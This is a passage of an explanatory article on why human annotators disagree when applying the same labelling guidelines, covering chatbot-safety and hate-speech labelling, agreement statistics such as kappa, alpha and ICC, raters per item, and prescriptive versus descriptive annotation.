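# Disagreement among human annotators who apply the same written labelling guidelines

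## What does an annotator do with written guidelines?

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", to text, images or other material used to train or test a computer system. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, or raters in some studies, and each thing they label, such as a social media post or a chatbot's reply, is called an item. Companies that build AI systems or run online platforms usually give annotators written guidelines that explain what each label means and when to use it. The companies hope that two people with the same guidelines will label the same item in the same way.

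In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) call disagreement over safety labels pervasive and trace it to misunderstandings of the task, rules that allow more than one reading, and real differences over what counts as harm. Each cause produces different labels on the same item, so it is seldom possible to tell from the labels alone which one was responsible.

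### An invented example

In an invented case, a company's guidelines contain the rule "The chatbot must not endorse harmful claims." A user writes that people with depression should throw away their tablets because doctors prescribe them only for the money. The chatbot answers, "It sounds as if you've had a lot on your mind. Any plans for the weekend?" Two annotators, A and B, have the guidelines open and must mark the reply safe or unsafe.

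Annotator A marks the reply safe because to endorse a claim is to express approval of it, and the reply doesn't mention tablets or doctors. Annotator B marks it unsafe because the user made a dangerous claim and got a friendly answer with no objection, which passes for agreement in ordinary conversation. Both can quote the rule in support, and both would point to the word "endorse".

Real raters have split over much the same thing. Oesterling's team studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters marked replies unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The safety experts who supplied the gold labels, which the dataset treats as correct, had marked such replies safe. The researchers inferred the raters' reasons by fitting a small, readable model to each rater's labels, rather than by asking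 them. They thought the dissenting raters had a point, because the policy left open whether a deflection is good enough.

### From guideline to dataset

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveys the advice on how to run an annotation project. Before A or B sees the item, the managers draw up a scheme, which is the list of permitted labels, and then the guidelines, which explain how to choose among them. Guidelines for complicated tasks can run to many pages, while those for online piecework often fit on the labelling screen. The managers then run a pilot study on a small sample, ideally one full of awkward cases, and rewrite whatever proved unclear. If a deflection had turned up in the company's pilot, someone might have added a line about changing the subject, but if none did, A and B get the rule unchanged.

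*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, includes long extracts from the guidelines its annotators used. Annotators had to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the guidelines gave examples for each term. When these criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but a much more helpful reply could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. For borderline cases, annotators were to ask which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their best judgment. Two conscientious annotators could easily disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly".

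The guidelines also changed during the project. Annotators first judged whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but the researchers replaced that question with narrower ones because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the reply. They also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed the instructions both times could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

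Annotators differ in their training and subject knowledge. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, typically with brief instructions. Trained annotators, often contractors, stay with a project longer and know how annotation works, but may not know the subject. Subject experts, such as doctors who label medical text, know the subject, but Klie and colleagues point out that they also need training because they may not know the project's rules.

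Most careful projects test annotators before they start work. OpenAI's candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked replies by quality, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement and a score of 6. Because flagging and ranking were judged by agreement with the researchers, a candidate who consistently interpreted "sensitive" differently was less likely to be hired, and the disagreements of rejected candidates never reached the data. The final team of about 40 contractors went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

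Annotators then label the items, generally in a web tool. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) lists several free ones, including Label Studio and doccano. OpenAI's screen showed the user's request on one side and a reply on the other, above a 1-to-7 scale for overall quality and a column of yes-or-no questions. One question was whether the reply "encourages or fails to discourage" violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. If the invented guidelines had used that phrase for harmful claims, B would plainly be right, since a remark about the weekend does not discourage anything, but their wording, "must not endorse", could also support A's reading.

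What A and B produce depends on the kind of label the project wants:

- A safety label is a verdict on one reply, usually safe or unsafe. This is where A and B part company.
- A preference label is a judgement that one reply is better than another. Suppose the alternative reply tells the user, kindly, that stopping the tablets suddenly can be dangerous. A and B may both prefer it, and then their quarrel over the deflection leaves no mark in the data at all.
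- A rubric score is a number on one of several separate scales, say harmlessness from 1 to 5 and helpfulness from 1 to 5. A might give the deflection a 4 for harmlessness and B a 2, while both give it a 1 for helpfulness.

After labelling, the managers check the work. They can calculate an agreement score, which measures how often annotators match beyond what chance would give, and they can include control items whose answers they already know. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used control items with online workers hired to write replies to instructions, adding three screening questions in the same format to each worker's 15 tasks. One was how many letter Rs there are in "strawberry", and another was how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes.

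Nobody can reasonably dispute the answer to the babysitting question, so a wrong answer is good evidence of carelessness. But if the deflection were used as a control item, and the expert who set the gold label read "endorse" as A does, B would fail the check for reading a vague word differently, and might have to redo a batch or leave the project. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that workers in insecure jobs respond to this kind of pressure by giving the answer they think the client wants. To the extent that this happens, some of the agreement in finished datasets is about what the client will accept.

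If several people labelled the item, someone must usually combine their labels into one, either by having a skilled annotator decide or by taking the majority label. If a third annotator sides with A, the finished dataset contains the conversation with the label "safe", and B's label survives only if the managers also publish the raw labels.

Actual projects are often less thorough than this account suggests. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Among those that used human annotators, 22% reported a pilot study, 18% reported training, 18% a qualification test and 9% control questions. Some surely did more than they reported. Klie coded all the publications himself, in repeated passes, so his judgements can't be checked against a second annotator's.

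### Where the labels go

Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model learns scores *r* such that the probability of an annotator preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The researchers encouraged annotators to mark ties, but left the ties out when they trained the reward model. Developers use safety labels to train safety classifiers, which flag text that looks harmful. They use labels of every kind in benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which they compare systems. In the invented example, if enough annotators think like A, a chatbot may learn that changing the subject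 is an acceptable way to deal with dangerous claims, and a benchmark with A's label as its gold label would count that response as acceptable.

### The assumption of one correct label

Gold labels, control items and majority votes all fit an older assumption that every item has one correct label, which the annotator has to find. On that assumption, disagreement is a sign of poor work. Either the designers defined the task badly or the annotators lacked training, and the remedy is to tighten the guidelines, retrain people or remove those who keep disagreeing with the rest. This view is partly right. Oesterling and colleagues report that some DICES raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had written, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. If B had done that, B would have been wrong.

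Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) was an early and deliberately provocative attack on the assumption. Its evidence came mostly from medical texts, in which annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They divided between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply and DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader who thinks hard can infer from this second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, while a quicker reader finds no clear relation. The task was the same for both sentences, so Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can indicate vagueness in the item or the labels, as well as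 a bad worker.

"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" lists the belief that detailed guidelines help as its third myth, after the beliefs that there is one truth and that disagreement is bad. It argues that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because annotators end up making choices that they may not think valid. Its example is a set of 2002 guidelines with a rule that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital. The company in the invented example could do something similar by adding the rule "Changing the subject is safe." A and B would then agree, but B would still think the reply dangerous. If the company needs one policy that everyone applies, B's private opinion may not matter.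 If it wants to know how people see such replies, the new rule has removed that information.

Another myth was that one annotator per item is enough. Aroyo and Welty observed that most items, often more than 90%, are labelled by only one annotator, while all the annotators label the small remainder so that managers can measure agreement. In their own experiments, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence. With one annotator, the company gets either A's label or B's and never finds out that the other was possible. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper in the same line of research, adds that even when many people label an item, a majority vote generally discards their disagreement.

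Some labels can still be better than others. Aroyo and Welty removed workers who regularly disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker, and they reported that their measures were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. Their broader thesis, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", goes far beyond the evidence. A few ambiguous sentences about typhus show that some items have no single right label under a given scheme, but the sentence about first-line treatment suggests that many others have one.

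The older practice has persisted. Bhandari's 2023 table of 22 hate-speech datasets lists 12 that merged their labels by majority and only one that kept individual labels. Munir and colleagues found researchers still treating annotators as faulty sensors of a single truth in work published up to 2025, but their review is openly critical and groups papers by theme, so it is weaker evidence of how common the habit is. DICES, by contrast, keeps each rater's label beside the experts' gold label, which let Oesterling's team see that raters had split over deflection.

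## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Researchers can calculate how far annotators agree when a dataset keeps every annotator's labels, as DICES does. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It usually overstates agreement because some labels match by chance. Two annotators who each mark 90% of replies safe at random will match on about 82% of them. Most other measures correct for chance, and different measures suit different kinds of label.

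### Kappa and alpha

The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It suits two annotators who sort the same items into categories, such as safe and unsafe. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators matched and *P*ₑ is the share on which luck would make them match, given how often each of them uses each label. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than luck, and a negative score means worse than luck.

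Suppose that A and B, the two annotators from the invented chatbot company, label 100 replies and agree on 90 of them. Their kappa depends heavily on how many replies they mark unsafe:

| | Unsafe label is rare | Unsafe label is common |
|---|---|---|
| Replies each annotator marks unsafe | 10 | 50 |
| Replies both mark unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Replies both mark safe | 85 | 45 |
| Agreement expected by luck | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
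| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Annotators A and B agree on 90 of 100 items whether the unsafe label is rare or common. When it is rare, chance alone would produce 82 matches, so they achieved 8 of the 18 possible matches beyond chance. When it is common, chance would produce only 50, so they achieved 40 of a possible 50. The same ten disagreements therefore reduce chance-corrected agreement far more when the label is rare.

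Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some regard it as a defect. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure, estimates agreement by luck differently. With two labels the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that the annotators mark unsafe. In the rare case the estimate is 0.18, which gives an AC1 of 0.88, compared with 0.80 in the common case. For safety data, where the aim is to find unsafe replies, kappa's low score seems the more useful warning, because A and B agreed on only 5 of the 15 replies that at least one of them marked unsafe. Still, nobody should compare the kappas of two datasets without checking how common each label is.

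Kappa is also less certain when the label is rare. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval is then about 0.12 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 when the label is common. James recommends that researchers publish such intervals, because a kappa of 0.44 reported alone looks much more exact than it is.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, provided that every item gets the same number of labels. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If *n* annotators label an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, this share is the sum of *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) over all the labels, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For example, when two of three annotators mark a reply unsafe, the share is 2/6, because one of the three pairs matches. The average share over all items replaces *P*ₒ, and *P*ₑ is calculated from the overall frequencies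 of the labels. The formula is otherwise the same as Cohen's.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits large crowdsourced projects in which nobody labels everything. It also works with ordered and numerical labels, because the researcher can choose how to measure the disagreement between two labels. Categorical labels either match or don't. For numbers, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Alpha is 0.45 for A and 0.80 for B, almost the same as kappa.

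### Numerical ratings

For rubric scores and other numerical ratings, psychologists and medical researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error))

*V*(raters) is the variation caused by some raters scoring higher than others overall, and *V*(error) is the remaining variation. This version measures absolute agreement, which requires raters to give the same scores. Another version leaves out *V*(raters) and measures consistency, which only requires raters to place the items in the same relation to one another.

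Consistency and absolute agreement can differ widely. If a strict rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 for harmlessness and a lenient rater scores them 3, 4 and 5, both put the replies in the same order with the same gaps. The variance between the replies is 1, the variance between the raters' averages of 2 and 4 is 2, and there is no residual variance. Consistency is therefore 1/1, a perfect score, while absolute agreement is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.

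The right version depends on how the scores will be used. If a developer only wants to know which reply each rater thought better, the strict and lenient raters are interchangeable. If the company blocks every reply that scores below 3, the strict rater blocks two of the three and the lenient rater blocks none. Researchers don't always choose this way. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of diagnostic interviews with adolescents, used the consistency version because its data were mostly continuous. That is a weak reason, since both versions take continuous data.

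The ICC also has one form for single ratings and another for the average of several ratings. The second is at least as high as the first when the ratings have any reliability. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.80" can't tell which form was reported.

### The customary thresholds

Several researchers have proposed thresholds for what counts as a good score. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a set of named bands for kappa in 1977, and Klaus Krippendorff gave the usual cut-offs for alpha in his textbook *Content Analysis*. Domenic Cicchetti's bands are common for the ICC. Mary McHugh has proposed different bands for kappa, and Terry Koo and Mae Li have done the same for the ICC.

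| Measure | Proposed by | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Kappa | McHugh | 0.40–0.59 weak, 0.60–0.79 moderate, 0.80–0.90 strong, above 0.90 almost perfect |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions, at least 0.80 for firm ones |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
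| ICC | Koo and Li | 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

The same agreement score can be rated differently depending on which bands are used. *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion*, a study of rugby league videos, used McHugh's bands, under which a kappa of 0.70 is moderate, but it would be substantial under Landis and Koch's. An ICC of 0.78 would be excellent in *A Reliable Method to Assess Keel Bone Fractures in Laying Hens*, which used Cicchetti's bands, but only good in *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, a meta-analysis that used Koo and Li's. The bands are best treated as conventions, mainly because none of them takes account of what the labels are for.

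In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) object to the kappa of at least 0.6 that publications typically require. This standard dates from a time when two graduate students would label balanced data under detailed guidelines. Crowd workers vary more in culture and training, and many of their tasks are subjective or concern rare events. Wong and colleagues put typical scores for judging the toxicity of online discussions between 0.2 and 0.4. With a fixed cut-off, a project would have to discard nearly all such data, however carefully people produced it. But a low score can also come from bad guidelines, and a researcher who simply ignores the cut-off cannot tell when this is the cause.

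### Comparing two pools of annotators

Wong and colleagues' answer is to have a second pool of annotators label the same items and to use that as the yardstick. Their measure, cross-replication reliability, is chance-corrected agreement between the two pools:

κₓ = 1 − *d*ₒ / *d*ₑ

To find *d*ₒ, the researcher pairs every label from the first pool with every label from the second pool on the same item, and calculates the share of pairs that differ. The calculation for *d*ₑ is the same, except that it pairs labels across the pools regardless of item. If each pool supplies one label per item, κₓ equals Cohen's kappa.

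A low κₓ could mean that the pools see the items differently, or merely that each pool is noisy. The normalised form separates the two by dividing by the pools' own reliabilities, *R*₁ and *R*₂:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Suppose two pools of annotators have reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, and κₓ between them is 0.22. All three figures are low, but noise within the pools would limit κₓ to √(0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.245 even if both pools saw the items in exactly the same way. The observed κₓ is about 90% of that limit (0.22 / 0.245 ≈ 0.90). The two pools therefore appear to be measuring the same thing, and if the researcher averaged enough labels from each, the two sets of averages would put the items in nearly the same order.

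The paper tested the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same platform and template. Agreement within a city varied widely by emotion. For "contemplation" it was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Only the pool of raters had changed, so this difference must come from the raters.

Three of the emotions show what the cross score adds:

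- For "sadness", reliability was 0.51 in Mexico City and 0.52 in Budapest, and κₓ was 0.47. Two strangers from different cities agreed nearly as well as two from the same city.
- For "contentment", reliability was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but κₓ was −0.03. Raters in each city agreed among themselves about who looked contented, and the two cities did not agree at all. Anyone who had collected data in only one of them would have seen a respectable score and suspected nothing.
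- For "awe", reliability was only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, and κₓ was 0.08. The normalised score was 0.69, so most of the apparent gulf between the cities was noise within them.

Wong and colleagues also compared the normalised score with an older statistic, the noise-corrected correlation between two pools' average ratings. Over 31 emotions and three pairs of cities, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99. This confirms that the normalised score measures what its inventors intended, in a form that also works for categories and missing labels. It is weaker evidence that individual scores are accurate, particularly when the reliabilities are tiny. For "contemplation" in Mexico City and Budapest, the normalised score is 0.90, but it rests on a κₓ of 0.07, and a change of 0.02 in κₓ would move it by about 0.25. The paper leaves confidence intervals to future work.

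### Asking the same annotator twice

Intra-annotator agreement compares one person's labels for the same items on two occasions, rather than labels from different people. Researchers hardly ever report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that did. Most of the papers that made the timing clear repeated the items within a single session, when annotators could easily remember their first answers.

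The few tests with a longer gap between rounds suggest that people are rather inconsistent with their own earlier labels. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked bilingual crowd workers to mark 96 texts as hateful or not, using a short definition and two examples, and invited them back at least two weeks later. The 22 who passed all the attention checks gave the same answer as before 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Individual rates ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Different annotators agreed with each other on 64.2% of the labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.28). Half of the texts had been switched between English and German for the second round, but the annotators were no less consistent on those.

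*Consistency is Key* describes a similar experiment with four tasks, including offensive language detection. Sixteen people labelled 50 items per task using the original instructions, then labelled them again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both rates would probably be higher on ordinary items.

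On the offensive-language items, annotators matched their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time and each other's labels 68.3% of the time. If the annotators were interchangeable, with the same leanings and the same amount of wavering, two of them would agree about as often as one agrees with their earlier self, or roughly 74% of the time. Real differences between people therefore account for only about 6 of the nearly 32 points of disagreement. This is a rough estimate, and memory of the first round could have raised self-agreement, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from each person's own uncertainty.

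*Consistency is Key* also proposes using the two kinds of agreement together. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers when asked again, the item is probably subjective, and if they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. The experiment did not support this proposal. Two trained researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks had no significant relation to the agreement scores. Agreement between the two researchers was also weak, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

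### How many annotators does each item need?

If individual labels are this noisy, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers who use averaged ratings generally still report the reliability of a single rating, which is lower. For numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* ratings:

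ICC(*k*) = *k* × ICC(1) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC(1))

Researchers tested the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of averaged ratings from the reliability of single ratings, on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. They had crowd workers rate all the pairs again in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each. Alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula's predictions were very close to the observed values for every number of ratings averaged, although they were based on only two ratings per pair. By the same formula, ratings with a single-rater reliability of 0.30 need 10 annotators per item for the average to reach 0.80, and ratings with a reliability of 0.20 need 16.

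The averaged figure is easy to misread. The study of hens reported an ICC of 0.985 for the average of 14 observers. The formula implies about 0.82 for one observer, which is the relevant number if only one person will examine each X-ray. A stable average also doesn't necessarily mean that people agree. If half of all annotators would score a reply 1 and the other half 5, the average of a large group will be near 3, a score that nobody gave. Wong and Paritosh advise researchers to report the reliability of both a single annotator and the average, and they know of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

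Developers who use a benchmark to compare two systems often need to know whether the result would hold if other people did the labelling, which is a different kind of repeatability. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more labels per item. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for a repeatable comparison on at least one way of scoring the systems, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. They add that extra items help more if the developer only wants to match the majority vote, while extra raters help more in capturing the range of opinion.

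The number of labels needed also depends a great deal on the data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a related simulation study, compared systems by their average error. For the MHS dataset, 200 labels were enough, with one per item, while the HS-Brexit dataset needed 10,000, with 100 per item.

These simulations treated the labels on one item as independent of the labels on the next. But one annotator labels many items, and a strict annotator shifts all of those labels in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, included this effect in their simulation. They drew raters and conversations at random from DICES, where every rater rated every conversation, to represent a round of human labelling. A second draw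 of raters represented system A, which behaves just as people do. System B was a similar draw with some of its answers (30% in the main results) changed at random. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated how reliably a statistical test would find A better than B. They ran one version that kept each rater's answers together across conversations, and another that drew new raters for every conversation, so that one rater's habits didn't carry over from one conversation to the next.

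Keeping the raters' answers together made the test harder to pass. When the systems were scored on how closely their spread of labels matched the human one, the best design with 1,000 labels went from 40 raters per conversation to 100. On Toxicity, a set of social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, the best design went from 9 raters per comment to 20, and the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 1,000. When the systems were scored against the majority vote instead, the number needed for Toxicity rose from 500 to 2,500, though one label per comment remained the best design.

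The direction of this result is convincing, but the figure of 100 labels per conversation is less reliable. It was the largest number the researchers tried, and with 1,000 labels it leaves only ten conversations. Ten may be enough to expose a system whose mistakes fall at random, as B's did, but a real chatbot might fail only on questions about medicine, and ten conversations could easily include no such questions. The lower figures for Toxicity are also doubtful. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results came to resemble Toxicity's, and they suspect that having so few raters explains both results. Ten or more annotators per item seems a reasonable minimum for measuring the range of opinion, but a company that needs only the majority label can often do better by spending the money on more items.

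### Agreement on the wrong label

All of these scores compare labels with other labels, not with the guidelines. James makes this point using the standard distinction between reliability (consistency) and validity (whether the labels capture what they should). Oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and tight deadlines can raise it by pushing annotators towards superficial judgements.

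Suppose that A and B label 100 conversations and both make the same mistake as the DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. In 10 conversations only the user writes anything objectionable, and in the other 90 nobody does. A and B both mark the same 10 unsafe. Their kappa is 1, but all 10 of those labels break the guideline. A second pool of annotators with the same misunderstanding would choose the same labels, and so would A and B if they repeated the task two weeks later. To discover the mistake, someone has to read the conversations and check the labels against the guideline.

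## Does it matter whether annotators apply a rule or give their own view?

Checking labels against the guideline only makes sense if the annotators were asked to follow it. Some projects collect people's own views of a text, and an annotator who ignores a company's policy in such a project has made no mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing). In prescriptive annotation, the managers write one view into the guidelines and ask every annotator to apply it, whatever they privately think. In descriptive annotation, the managers ask annotators for their own views and expect the answers to differ.

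### What each paradigm is for

Prescriptive annotation suits a platform that wants software to enforce its content policy. The policy may be contestable, but the platform needs to apply the same policy to everyone. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders read the chosen view and object to it.

Descriptive annotation suits research into what people believe. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of which human values readers find in social media posts, treats its labels as descriptive because no single label would be right for everyone. Röttger and colleagues compare such a dataset to a survey, and like a survey, it needs many people to represent a population, with dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they mention collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

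Disagreement calls for different responses in the two cases. In a prescriptive project, it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the managers should find out which. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the experts who label the pilot sample discuss their disagreements to find imprecise definitions. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be the finding or the result of carelessness, and it is hard to tell which because there is no correct label to check against. An agreement score shows how divided opinion is, but it is weak evidence of how well the annotators worked.

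In the invented case of A and B, the company has to define "endorse" if it is applying its policy. If it wants personal views, it should keep both labels and ask more people.

A project that chooses neither paradigm ends up in what Röttger and colleagues call an "undesirable middle ground". They reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and found two that fitted neither paradigm clearly. One gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, but left them to judge, for example, whether a tweet's hashtag was "problematic". The other gave a brief definition that depended partly on the annotator's reading of the author's intent. A platform can't rely on such labels to reflect a policy, because the annotators' opinions are mixed into them. A researcher can't infer public opinion from them either, because the annotators were trying to follow a definition and there were seldom more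 than three per post. Röttger and colleagues claim that most work in the field doesn't address the choice between paradigms. Their review only weakly supports this, since it covers a selection of datasets and places the other nine nearer to one paradigm or the other.

### The experiment with three groups

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by having three groups of 20 crowd workers label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The workers all lived in the UK, and each group had ten men and ten women. The tweets came from an existing hate-speech dataset, and the three original annotators had split two to one on every tweet chosen. For half of the tweets, the majority label was hateful.

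The groups read different instructions before labelling. The personal-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The full-guidelines group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and was told to set personal feelings aside and given a link to detailed guidelines. The short-definition group answered the same question as the full-guidelines group but had only a one-sentence definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

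| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The full-guidelines group agreed far more often than the other groups. Kappa can also shift merely because one label becomes rarer, but that doesn't explain the difference here. The published figures imply that the less common label made up between about 17% and 21% of the answers in every group.

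The result for the short-definition group seems the most useful for anyone running an annotation project. These annotators had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed no better than people giving their opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which tweets divided each group. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views. A company that used this prompt would mostly collect opinions while believing that annotators had applied its definition.

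The experiment doesn't show that the full-guidelines group labelled correctly, since the published analysis doesn't compare that group's labels with an expert's reading of the guidelines. The project's public repository, *annotation paradigms*, holds the guidelines and every annotator's labels, so anyone can investigate this.

The study has narrower limits too. Its tweets were chosen to divide people, so the kappas don't estimate agreement on ordinary data. It covered one topic and one set of guidelines, and worse guidelines might have raised agreement much less. The labels were binary, whereas a five-point scale would have let annotators disagree about degree. The two rule-based groups also aren't perfectly comparable, because only the full-guidelines prompt told annotators to disregard their feelings. That one sentence is unlikely to explain the whole rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but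 it could have contributed.

### What a definition does on its own

An earlier study, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), had already given reason to doubt the usefulness of short definitions. It used German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. Six researchers who knew the published definitions of hate speech first labelled the tweets, two to a tweet, and reached an alpha of only 0.38. In an online survey, 56 people then judged whether each of 20 of the tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Of these people, 25 were randomly assigned to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and 31 to see no definition.

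Agreement was very low with or without the definition, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29 across the three questions. But the definition did change some of the answers:

| | With definition | Without definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets judged to be hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets the participant would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |

The difference in hate-speech judgements could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but the difference in bans probably isn't (p = 0.01). People who saw the definition gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that participants moved their own opinions towards the definition. Another possible explanation is that the definition came from Twitter's rules and stated what users may not do, so participants who thought a tweet fitted it had more or less learned already that Twitter bans such tweets. Either way,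 the definition shifted people's answers without bringing them closer together, and roughly the same thing happened to the short-definition group in the later experiment.

Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators needed clearer criteria. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, instead tried not asking annotators about hate speech at all. They gave 15 comments from Maltese news sites to 24 people, mostly academics and students. Half read the definition in Malta's Criminal Code and marked each comment as hate speech or not. The other half answered smaller questions about whether the comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whom it targeted, and how it expressed that attitude, such as through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. From these answers, the researchers classified a comment as hate speech if it was negative,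 targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

Agreement on the verdict was 76.8% (Fleiss' kappa 0.54) with the legal definition and 84.6% (0.69) with the smaller questions. The test used 15 comments, so the gap could shrink or disappear in a larger one. Some participants said they still felt tempted to mark a comment as negative when it clashed with their own views.

### Judging facts and judging violations

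Breaking a rule into smaller questions assumes that the answers add up to the verdict people would give if asked directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested that assumption and found that it fails. They wrote four simple rules, and an item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features.

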